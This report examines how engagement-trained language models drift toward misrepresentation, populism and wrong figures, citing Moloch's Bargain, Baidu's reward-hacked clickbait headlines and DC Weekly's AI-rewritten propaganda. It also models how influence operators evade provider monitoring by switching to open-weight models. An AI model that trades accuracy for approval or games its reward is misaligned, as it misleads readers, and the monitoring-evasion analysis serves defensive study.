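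The third step can turn readers' mild preference for a word into frequent use of it by the model. If DPO reaches its theoretical optimum, the trained model gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Suppose that headlines containing "shocking" score 0.47 higher than similar headlines without it. They would then win only about 62% of comparisons. But with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds that the model uses the word by e^4.7, or about 110, which is enough to take it from 0.7% of headlines to 43.7%. The values 0.47 and 0.1 are illustrative, chosen to match the observed change.

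A headline that calls an ordinary story "shocking" exaggerates, even if every fact in it is true. When a model uses the word in 43.7% of its headlines, its choice of the word no longer depends on what the stories contain. The gain in clicks may also be illusory, since readers would presumably stop noticing a word that appears in nearly half of the headlines they see.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

The best-known claim that competition for attention makes models deceptive comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The two Stanford researchers trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed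 the models to be as appealing as possible while remaining faithful to the source.

GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. El and Zou print two sample biographies, one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and one of a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing texts, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one.

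The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two texts about a source *a*, and training kept only the text *m* that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that the model had written before it. The loss was

L = −log π(*m* | *a*),

so the model simply became more likely to write what had won. The other method, text feedback, added a second task. The model also had to predict the comments *t*₁ to *t*₂₀ that the characters had made about the two texts, which changed the loss to

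L = −log π(*m* | *a*) − Σ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, both texts).

Neither formula contains a term for accuracy, so a false detail that wins votes counts as much as a true one. Only the instruction in the prompt discourages false details.

GPT-4o checked every text for harm by answering fixed questions, which the researchers call probes. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and its populism check covered charged phrases such as "take back". For disinformation, it checked only for numbers or quantitative claims absent from the source. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of disinformation and doesn't require an intention to deceive. In a check of 100 answers, human judgements matched GPT-4o's 90% of the time, except for unsafe encouragement, where they matched 80% of the time.

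The table gives the share of texts that each probe flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Model and problem | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Qwen, populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
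| Llama, populism in elections | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Qwen, disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Llama, disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
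| Llama, unsafe encouragement in posts | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the rates rose, but from low levels. The most quoted result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which means that flagged posts by Qwen rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Flagged posts by Llama fell from about 80 to 57, although training made its posts more popular too. After training, Qwen still added unsupported numbers less often than Llama did.

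The abstract reports a 7.5% boost in engagement for Qwen's posts. This figure is an excess win rate, not an increase in likes. The trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points more than the 50% expected from an even match.

The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different rows of the results. It presents a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9% and 14.0%. For elections, the abstract mixes the two models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9% in votes, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The abstract pairs that gain with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, which are the results for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where votes rose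 by only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from the same row.

A small numerical error is enough to trigger the disinformation probe. A news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post gave both figures correctly, but after text feedback it put the number of deaths at 80. As with the altered detail in the library story, nobody had asked the model for the false figure. But the untrained model avoided the error by leaving out the numbers, so part of the rise in flagged posts may come from models learning to include more figures, some of them wrong. The probe also counts 80 deaths instead of 78 the same as an invented massacre, and it misses misleading omissions and made-up quotations.

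El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again for both models and both training methods. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The repeat also shows that the most quoted figure, a 189% increase in flagged posts, is unstable. After training with text feedback, Qwen reached the same rate of flagged posts for both audiences, 4.79%. But the increase was only 77% in the repeat, because the untrained model's rate was 2.70% rather than 1.66%. The audience doesn't affect what an untrained model writes, so that difference is probably noise.

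People judged only one of the three tasks. In an online survey, 38 participants compared pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This closely matches the simulated result. The reported probability of a chance result, about 1 in 6,400, is too low because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them. Participants also didn't have the products, so they couldn't check the pitches against them. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

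When the researchers tried to repeat the experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's programming interface, the company's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model faces no such check, and one training run for an 8B model took only one or two hours on a single processor.

Rewarding a model for approval alone seems to encourage populism and misrepresentation even when nobody asks for them, since both results held up with both audiences. The experiment doesn't reliably measure how much honesty is lost for a given gain in popularity. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers, so popularity and honesty need not conflict.

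### Trials with real users

Simulated characters may be easier to please than people. The largest trial with real users took place on Facebook, where Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's model, AdLlama, on clicks.

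Many advertisers had already tested several texts with the same image and the same target audience. The researchers paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and used the pairs for preference optimisation of a 7B Llama 2 model. They penalised the model for straying too far from its original style and for length, because it tended to write too much, but not for inaccuracy. They used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are what advertisers really want but are too rare to provide a clear signal.

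The trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. Each advertiser received, at random, either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), and Meta's system favours whichever version performs best. Having more versions to choose from could therefore raise clicks even if the wording were no better.

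Jiang and colleagues show that training on clicks works with real people, but their main results include no measure of whether the advertisements became less accurate. The trial therefore can't confirm or refute *Moloch's Bargain*. Unlike in the simulations, an advertiser had to select each text before anyone saw it. Advertisers are legally responsible for their claims and know their own products, so they may have rejected some false suggestions, whereas the owner of a content farm has less reason to check.

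In a trial at the Chinese internet company Baidu, accuracy counted as well as engagement. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, trained Qwen3-14B to write several headlines for each item in a feed with about 100 million daily users. Another program then chose a headline for each user, based on data such as age, education and recent interests. The training reward combined a predicted click score, learned from 8 million pairs of headlines, with bonuses for novelty and variety. A separate model penalised headlines that were unsafe or inconsistent with the item.

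The system raised the click-through rate by 2.57% over the original headlines, and dwell time, the time that users spend reading or watching, by 0.87%. Chen and colleagues conclude from the longer dwell time that the headlines were not mere clickbait, but this is weak evidence. If dwell time means a user's total time, it rose by less than clicks did, so users spent slightly less time per click than before.

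Chen and colleagues' better evidence comes from an offline test on 50,000 items, in which they removed the penalty for inconsistency and retrained the model. The predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a measure of whether the item supported the headline fell from 80.17 to 47.32. They call this reward hacking and describe the resulting headlines as clickbait or inventions that differed wildly from the content. They did not show these headlines to users, so the extra clicks are only predicted, and a scoring program can be badly wrong, as the headline about wearable devices showed.

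The comparison still illustrates the incentive well. With the penalty, the model was more consistent than one that only imitated popular headlines (80.17 against 75.66) and had a higher predicted click score (11.38 against 9.16). Accuracy and appeal could therefore improve together up to a point, beyond which the penalty lowers predicted clicks. A platform that depends on returning users has a reason to accept that loss, but a content farm may not.

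### Training for more than engagement

Baidu's penalty for inconsistency is one way to stop a model from pursuing engagement at any price. Cheng and colleagues used a related method to limit political slant. They first trained a model to produce a score *s*, which is higher for less polarising text. They then trained on the same pairs of more and less engaging articles as before, but with the loss

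−log σ( [ *r*(winner) − *r*(loser) − *w*₂(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser)) ] / *w*₁ ),

where *w*₁ is the weight on engagement, *w*₂ is the weight on low polarisation, and the two add up to 1. If the more engaging version is also more polarising, the extra term makes the loss smaller from the start, so the model learns less from that pair. If the more engaging version is less polarising, the loss is larger and the model learns more from it. The model therefore learns mainly from examples of how to be interesting without being divisive.

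With equal weights, engagement rose by 2.13 points over the originals and polarisation by 0.80. Training on engagement alone had raised them by 2.57 and 1.75. The combined method thus kept about 83% of the gain in engagement with less than half the increase in polarisation.

This was possible because engagement and polarisation depend on partly different features of the writing. A strong opening and a good narrative structure mattered most for engagement, while provocative language and a lack of balance mattered most for polarisation. The model trained on both aims used less provocative language and gave more balanced accounts than the model trained on engagement alone.

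Further reductions in slant considerably reduced engagement. The trend across nine models trained with different weights implies that raising *w*₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. Starting from a model that had learned to imitate less polarising articles produced articles that were 0.78 points less polarising than the originals and equally engaging. Simply telling ChatGPT to weight the aims differently hardly changed its articles.

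Text with low polarisation can still be sensational, so a publisher who limits one kind of distortion may get another. For the article about coronavirus tests, the model trained for both engagement and low polarisation kept polarisation at the original level of 6 but invented the headline "Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines". The model trained for engagement alone kept the newspaper's plain headline.

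Wang, Sudhir and Zhou use a method that does not require listing the distortions in advance. A language model is given small batches of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won, such as a clear protagonist or a detail that matters to the intended readers. The researchers keep the reasons that improve the generated headlines across all the training data, search for the best combination, and supply it to the model as text during fine-tuning. The setting β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The list of reasons is meant to limit the direction of that movement, by giving the model better explanations for a headline's success than the use of words such as "shocking".

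Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time, and neither about 30% of the time. *From What Works to Why It Works* also reports less clickbait, less hyperbole and a wider vocabulary, although the method targets none of these directly. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once. The method's advantage was greatest when training data were scarce. However, evaluators' preferences don't measure clicks or establish that a headline is true to its article.

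Publishers can also restrain a model while it writes, without retraining it. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* uses two small classifiers, one for engagement tactics and one for clickbait, to adjust the probability of each possible next word. Settings for engagement and restraint control how strongly the classifiers do this. The classifiers learned from Reuters headlines and from clickbait versions that GPT-4o mini wrote. The clickbait classifier identified clickbait almost perfectly in new examples of the same kind.

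Real headlines are harder for the system, and some of its samples are worse with restraint than without it. One neutral headline reported that the arms company Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without restraint, the system turned this into a question about what was behind the $450 million investment. With restraint, it wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which leaves out the amount and hints at a scandal. The study leaves tests with readers and real clicks to future work.

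## Models of what misleading text costs to produce

Influence operations and most content farms keep their finances secret, so anyone estimating how much a language model saves them has to rely on wages in job advertisements, AI companies' price lists, and guesses about how fast a person can check the model's output. The estimates are rough, but some of them change little with different guesses.

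### The forecast of 2023

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues forecast that language models would make influence operations cheaper. They expected new groups to start running campaigns they could not previously afford, and existing operators to publish more. Some labour-intensive tactics would also become affordable, such as writing a separate version of an article for each type of reader or arguing with people individually.

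They also expected fewer of the mistakes that expose campaigns. Russian military intelligence once ran a fake news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, under the names of invented journalists. The journalists began to plagiarise one another, and an editor who had received one of their articles started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, until some of them investigated. A model that writes a long article in seconds makes it unnecessary to plagiarise or hire freelancers.

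To show that savings were plausible, Goldstein and colleagues compared the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L*ₕ, with the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, *L*ᵣ. If running the model costs next to nothing, it saves money whenever

*L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ > 1/*p*,

where *p* is the usable share. If one output in five is good enough, a reviewer only has to get through more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. They described the forecast as speculative, and they put no dollar figures on the saving.

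### The cost of one post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of three ways to produce a short social media post: a person writes it, a model writes it and a person checks it, or a model writes it and nobody checks it.

A worker who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour without a model produces each post for *w*/*L* dollars. Calculating the cost per post with a model and a reviewer takes three steps.

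1. Checking an output is *a* times as fast as writing a post, so the worker checks *aL* outputs an hour, and each check costs *w*/(*aL*).
2. Running the model costs *IC* per output (short for inference cost). Every output therefore costs *w*/(*aL*) + *IC*, whether it is any good or not.
3. Only a share *p* of the outputs is usable, so the operator needs 1/*p* of them on average to get one post. At *p* = 0.25, that means paying for four.

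A usable post therefore costs

(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) / *p*.

Musser's average for *w*/*L* is $0.44. With *a* = 5, checking an output costs 8.8 cents, and adding an *IC* of $0.01 brings the total to 9.8 cents per output.

| How the operator produces a post | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | – |
| Model and reviewer, *p* = 0.25 | $0.39 | 11% |
| Model and reviewer, *p* = 0.75 | $0.13 | 70% |
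| Model alone, every output posted | $0.01 | 98% |

Setting the human cost equal to the cost with a reviewer gives the usable share at which the operator breaks even:

*p* = 1/*a* + *IC*/(*w*/*L*),

or about 0.22 with these numbers. Below that, the reviewer spends so much time rejecting bad posts that it would be cheaper to write good ones.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. The average break-even point was a usable share of 0.25, with 95% of the results between 0.12 and 0.51. At a usable share of 0.75, an operator would save just over $3 million on ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimates, from the size of data files that Twitter released, that the accounts linked to Serbia and those linked to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million times in total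 by the end of 2021. However, some of those posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which a language model would not have made cheaper to produce.

These savings apply to an operator who wants the same number of posts as before. An operator with a fixed budget could instead publish about 3.4 times as many, and the Russian-linked site DC Weekly raised its output after adopting a language model.

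### Which inputs are out of date

The wage figures come from Russian sources from 2014 to 2022. Job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. A reporter who applied to a similar organisation in 2022 heard that it paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for 200 comments a shift. Workers who ran whole Twitter accounts wrote only five or six posts an hour. Combining these figures in different ways gives a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 per human-written post. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, cites a later report of $660 a month for 100 comments a day, or 22 cents a comment, assuming staff work every day.

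Old wages have little effect on the percentage saved when the model costs very little to run, because the percentage is then approximately 1 − 1/(*ap*), which does not depend on the wage. Halving the cost of a human post to 22 cents halves the dollars saved but lowers the percentage saved at *p* = 0.75 only from 70% to 67%.

The estimate of the reviewing speed-up *a* is a more serious weakness, because the break-even point depends almost entirely on it. Musser had no measurements from propaganda work and took the range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. Someone checking a post has to judge whether it sounds like its supposed author, such as a retired teacher from Ohio, and this may take more or less time than checking a line of code.

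The cost of running a model has changed most. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4's output. Its *Pricing* page still lists GPT-4 at that rate, but lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20. The cost of generating a 40-token post, the length Musser assumed, has therefore fallen from about a quarter of a cent to 0.005 cents. Musser's average of about one cent was already high because it allowed for operators running a model on their own inefficient hardware.

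Musser did not settle on a value for the usable share. The compliance rates that Quelle and colleagues measured in July 2026 are a rough guide, although a post can repeat the requested claim and still be too dull to use. Ministral 14B complied 90.7% of the time, so a post would cost 11 cents with the inputs above. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied only 9.0% of the time, so a post would cost $1.09, far more than one written by a human.

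But this overstates the protection, because it assumes the operator pays a person to read every refusal, and software can discard most of them. Haiku wrote a post in 19.1% of cases. For each usable post, the operator would spend 11 cents running the model 11 times and 19 cents having someone check about two posts. The total of 30 cents is less than a human-written post costs. On these assumptions, even Haiku, the most cautious of the 17 models, would save the operator money, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

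### A 1,000-word article at the prices of late 2026

Companies charge separately for input (the tokens a model reads) and output (the tokens it writes). Suppose that an operator supplies a news report and instructions, 2,000 tokens in all, and the model writes 1,000 words, or about 1,400 tokens. The cost is

(2,000 × input price + 1,400 × output price) / 1,000,000,

with both prices in dollars per million tokens.

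| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30.00 | $60.00 | 14.4 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 9.0 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 7.2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.2 cents |

The two GPT-6.2 prices are what OpenAI charges large business customers, and the others come from its public list for developers. The calculation leaves out the tokens that recent models often use for reasoning before they answer. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the GPT-6.2 Sol article would cost 6.8 cents instead of 1.8.

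Measured costs are in the same range. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write misleading articles, for which the companies charged an average of 1.45 cents each, from 0.13 cents for Grok 4.1 Fast to 4.34 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages exclude refusals. When asked plainly, the models refused about two-thirds of requests to invent a story and 85% of requests to distort a real one. An article from a plain request cost 0.77 cents, so even if each refusal cost as much as an article, a distorted story would cost about 5 cents.

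Checking an article costs more than generating it, so an organisation that tries to check every article will spend more than the people producing them. Huang and colleagues estimate that an automated fact-checker with web search cost 17.86 cents per article, 12 times the average cost of generation and 169 times the cost with the cheapest model. The ratio depends on the price of a search, which they assumed to be 2.5 cents. OpenAI charges 1 cent, and at that price checking would cost about 11 cents per article, seven to eight times the average cost of generation.

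### Why the reviewer matters more than the price of the model

Suppose a person earning $5 an hour takes four hours to write an article, which therefore costs $20. If checking is five times as fast as writing, a reviewer at the same wage spends 48 minutes on each machine-written draft, which costs $4. If generating each draft costs 2 cents and three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a publishable article costs $5.36, almost all of it the reviewer's wage.

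A cheaper model makes little difference to the cost of an article that a person reviews. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Luna cuts the price of generation by 98%, but the total cost of a reviewed article falls only from $5.45 to $5.34. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Luna's output price fell from $6.00 to $1.20 per million tokens in the summer of 2026. That cut would save the operator about one cent per article, while dismissing the reviewer would save more than $5.

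The operator then publishes the bad articles along with the good ones. Let *D* be the damage that one bad article does to the operator, for example by exposing the site or losing it an advertiser. Publishing without a check costs (1 − *p*) × *D* per article on average, and checking costs *w*/(*aL*). It pays to drop the reviewer if

(1 − *p*) × *D* < *w*/(*aL*).

In the example, a quarter of the drafts are bad and a check costs $4, so the reviewer is worth keeping only if a bad article would cost the operator more than $16. A content farm with hundreds of interchangeable sites may never lose that much from one absurd story, but an influence operation that has spent two years building a believable fake journalist could lose far more. Musser mentions a network of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message in 2023, which suggests nobody was reading the posts before they went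 out.

If the usable share rises to 0.99, the threshold rises from $16 to $400. Greater reliability therefore changes an operator's costs much more than price cuts do, because it lets more operators work without people. It would also make such operations harder for outsiders to recognise, because blunders are one of the better signs and fewer would get through.

### How many readers an article needs

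A site funded by advertising also has to earn back what an article costs. Suppose, for illustration, that advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, or half a cent per view. The $20 article then needs 4,000 views to pay for itself, the reviewed article at $5.36 needs 1,072, and an unreviewed article at 2 cents needs four.

For $20, an operator can publish one article by a person or 1,000 by a model. If one of the 1,000 gets 4,000 views and the rest get none, the operator still breaks even, and so hardly needs to guess which articles will attract readers. Four readers are enough to cover the cost of a model's article, so accurate articles on obscure subjects also become worth publishing. Cheap text therefore does not favour only misleading articles.

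Publishers have an incentive to distort because it can raise their income. If a false headline raises views from 3,000 to 5,000, it brings in another $10, whether the article cost $20 or 2 cents to produce. That turns a $5 loss on the $20 article into a $5 profit, and it adds to the profit the 2-cent article was already making. The prospect of losing readers' trust restrains publishers, but this restraint is weaker for a site that cost almost nothing to fill, because it has little trust to lose.

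### What monitoring by AI companies can achieve

Musser treats monitoring and account closures by the company that runs a model as an added cost for propagandists. If the company detects misuse in any one output with probability λ, and each closed account costs the operator *P*, monitoring adds λ*P*/*p* to the cost of a usable post, where *p* is the share of outputs that are usable. The cost is divided by *p* because unusable outputs can also expose the operator. Musser assumes that regaining access takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. With the earlier inputs and a usable share of 0.75, the costs are as follows.

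| Chance of detection per output | Average outputs before a ban | Added cost per post | Total cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9 cents | 14 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 9 cents | 22 cents |
| 10% | 10 | 91 cents | $1.04 |

Musser finds the same pattern across nearly all the random combinations. At detection rates below 0.1%, monitoring hardly affects the operator. Between 0.1% and 1%, the costs become noticeable, and somewhere between 1% and 10% they use up the whole saving. The operator then goes back to human writers at 44 cents, and better detection has no further effect. This happens at 3.4% in the example, and Musser's own estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%.

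Catching one output in 25 would be very difficult because a single post seldom reveals its purpose. The assumed penalty may also be too high for 2026. An operator who could open new accounts automatically for 50 cents each would pay only about 7 cents more per post at a detection rate of 10%, and would keep using the model.

An operator can also replace the monitored model with an open-weight one, whereas the calculation so far assumes that people are the only alternative. Suppose that 75% of the monitored model's outputs are usable and 70% of the open model's. A post then costs 13.1 cents with the monitored model and 14.0 cents with the open model. The operator switches once monitoring adds more than 0.9 cents per post, which happens at a detection rate of about 0.1%. Monitoring can therefore cost the operator at most about $93,000 over ten million posts, compared with $3 million if there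 were no open model.

Musser's list of results gives $740,000 for this case, with an upper bound of $3.0 million, which looks like a mistake. The paper's own formula gives about $96,000 on average and cannot exceed about $930,000 with any of the inputs. The formula also agrees with the paper's statement elsewhere that an open model 90% as good as the monitored one would keep the cost below $250,000.

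Monitoring how people use a closed model has no deterrent effect if an open model is better for the task. Open models may already be better for spreading state propaganda. The open-weight Ministral 14B promoted the claims that Quelle and colleagues tested about twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did, although GPT-5.6 Sol probably writes better.

Other considerations favour open models. Musser estimates that if $600 of fine-tuning makes an open model as good as a monitored one, the expense pays off after roughly 130,000 outputs, even at a detection rate of only 0.1%. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small models on private machines suit covert operators who care more about deniability than about the best possible text. Goldstein and colleagues also expected operators to make this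 choice in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*. Training a large model from scratch would rarely make sense, because at $4.6 million it would pay off only after some 410 million outputs.

In a companion article for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the analysis, Musser suggests that small or loosely organised campaigns may keep using monitored services out of habit, even when they know they are being watched. Monitoring can then reveal who the operators are, a benefit that the cost model leaves out.

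### Accounts and audiences

Perhaps the saving on text hardly matters, because text was never the main expense. A post also needs an account to publish it and people to see it. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial users. The simulation assumes that a post can change a user's opinion only after it has been shown to that user, which is hard to dispute.

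Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If text makes up a fifth of an operation's budget, making it 70% cheaper reduces the total by only 14%. Musser replies that an existing propaganda outlet already has its accounts and only has to choose how to produce the posts. This argument is reasonable for the Internet Research Agency, but less so for the newcomers discussed in the 2023 forecast.

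Basic accounts are cheap. To open one, an operator usually needs a phone number that can receive a verification code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of a verification at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show identification. WhatsApp accounts cost about a dollar on average worldwide. If an American account publishes 20 posts before the platform removes it, verification adds 1.3 cents to the cost of each post. That is more than the unchecked text costs to generate, but much less than paying a reviewer to check it.

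Fake popularity is cheap too. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought 17,442 comments on their own advertisements for €121, or 0.7 euro cents each, in an annual NATO StratCom COE test reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. But such comments come from fake accounts and do not show that anyone read the advertisements. Five weeks after the purchases in the wider test, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts involved, although TikTok had removed only 4%.

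Genuine readers are harder to buy. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also ran advertisements from fake accounts and obtained 206,234 views for €130, about €0.63 per thousand. A content farm could advertise its articles at that price, but it earns nothing until somebody clicks. If it earned $5 per thousand article views, roughly one in eight people who saw the advertisement would have to click to cover the advertisement's cost. In Meta's trial on Facebook, about 3% clicked. At that rate, a thousand visits would cost about €21 and bring in $5, however little the article cost to write. A content farm therefore depends on free traffic from search engines, recommendation feeds and readers' sharing, whereas an influence operation can accept the loss in order to reach people.

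## Observed use in covert political campaigns

Influence operations hide who writes their articles, so outsiders seldom learn when one starts using a language model or what changes as a result. The best-documented exception is DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as a Washington news outlet. Its operators accidentally published some of the model's notes about its instructions, and researchers downloaded almost all of the site before anyone exposed it.

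### A newspaper as a disguise

DC Weekly claimed to have begun as a printed weekly more than 20 years earlier, and it listed 17 journalists. Linvill and Warren (2023) report in *Infektion's Evolution* that no such newspaper existed and that none of the journalists appeared to be real. The photograph of the senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", showed the author Judy Batalion. Early internet records connected the site to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016.

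The site helped pass off invented stories as American news. Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering and divide it into three stages. One story, about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, went through all three within a week.

1. Placement: on 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had worked at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and had her dismissed. The woman was really a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg.
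2. Layering: from 2 October, several African news sites ran the story, and a Nigerian one listed it among its sponsored content. Russian media then cited the Nigerian site as their source.
3. Integration: DC Weekly published the story on 3 October as the work of an American outlet. Users of X shared it in English more than 20,000 times.

The invented stories did not require a language model. DC Weekly had published one of the same type on 31 August, three weeks before it began using a model to rewrite the news. It used the model to fill the rest of the site, because a newspaper containing only a dozen scandals about Ukraine and its allies would have looked suspicious.

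### From copying to rewriting

The operators originally filled the site with copied articles, most of them from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. They replaced the name of the source with their site's name, apparently by software, which produced phrases such as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft". Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit.

On 20 September 2023, the articles stopped matching other websites word for word. Many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a Fox News article from the same day. Linvill and Warren concluded that a model was now scoring articles for importance and rewriting the chosen ones with a set slant. The site presumably used the scores to select articles, either automatically or as guidance for an editor.

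They could reconstruct this because some articles, fewer than 1%, ended with a note that the model had added about its instructions. One report of an execution in Florida ended with a note that it did not mention Fox News. Three articles ended with an explanation of why they had received a score of 75. Other notes described the intended slant, which was cynical about NATO and the American government, favourable to Republicans and hostile to Democrats, large corporations and drug companies.

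The operators applied the slant to every article. On the first day, a hurricane report became an attack on Fox's forecasters for "Profiting off Fear and Misery", and an article about a 9/11 ceremony was headlined "Reflecting on 9/11: Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". Linvill and Warren suggest that these failures may have led the operators to introduce the scores. Even so, dozens of later articles about the war between Israel and Hamas contained irrelevant complaints about corporations and drug companies. The operators also published at least one article containing a statement that it did not follow the biased instructions.

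Evidently nobody was checking every article. This saved a reviewer's wages, the largest cost in the earlier calculations, but researchers learned the date of the switch and the intended slant from the notes. One note also identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3, though models are often wrong about their own version.

### What changed after the switch

The site's abrupt change of method created a natural experiment. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. They found that its daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the more active part of the earlier period, and that its content also changed.

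| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The four scores compare June with October. Each is a classifier's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fits the description.

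The site had slowed down sharply in August, so comparing the weeks just before and just after the switch would exaggerate the model's contribution. Wack and colleagues instead calculated the 2.4-fold increase in output relative to the busier months before the slowdown. They also found a significant increase using a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at the date of the switch, but the slowdown is more likely to have distorted that result.

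Nobody outside the operation knows why output fell. The mix of sources stayed the same, so the operators may have neglected the old system while they built the new one. But if they had run short of staff or money and then received more of both, the new resources could explain part of the later rise. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other internal changes.

The model plausibly caused the rise by increasing the supply of suitable articles. DC Weekly had been copying its articles, so its operators needed ones that already had the right slant. With the model, they could take almost any mainstream report, add the slant and disguise where it came from. Cheaper writing is an unlikely explanation, because copying articles costs even less than generating them.

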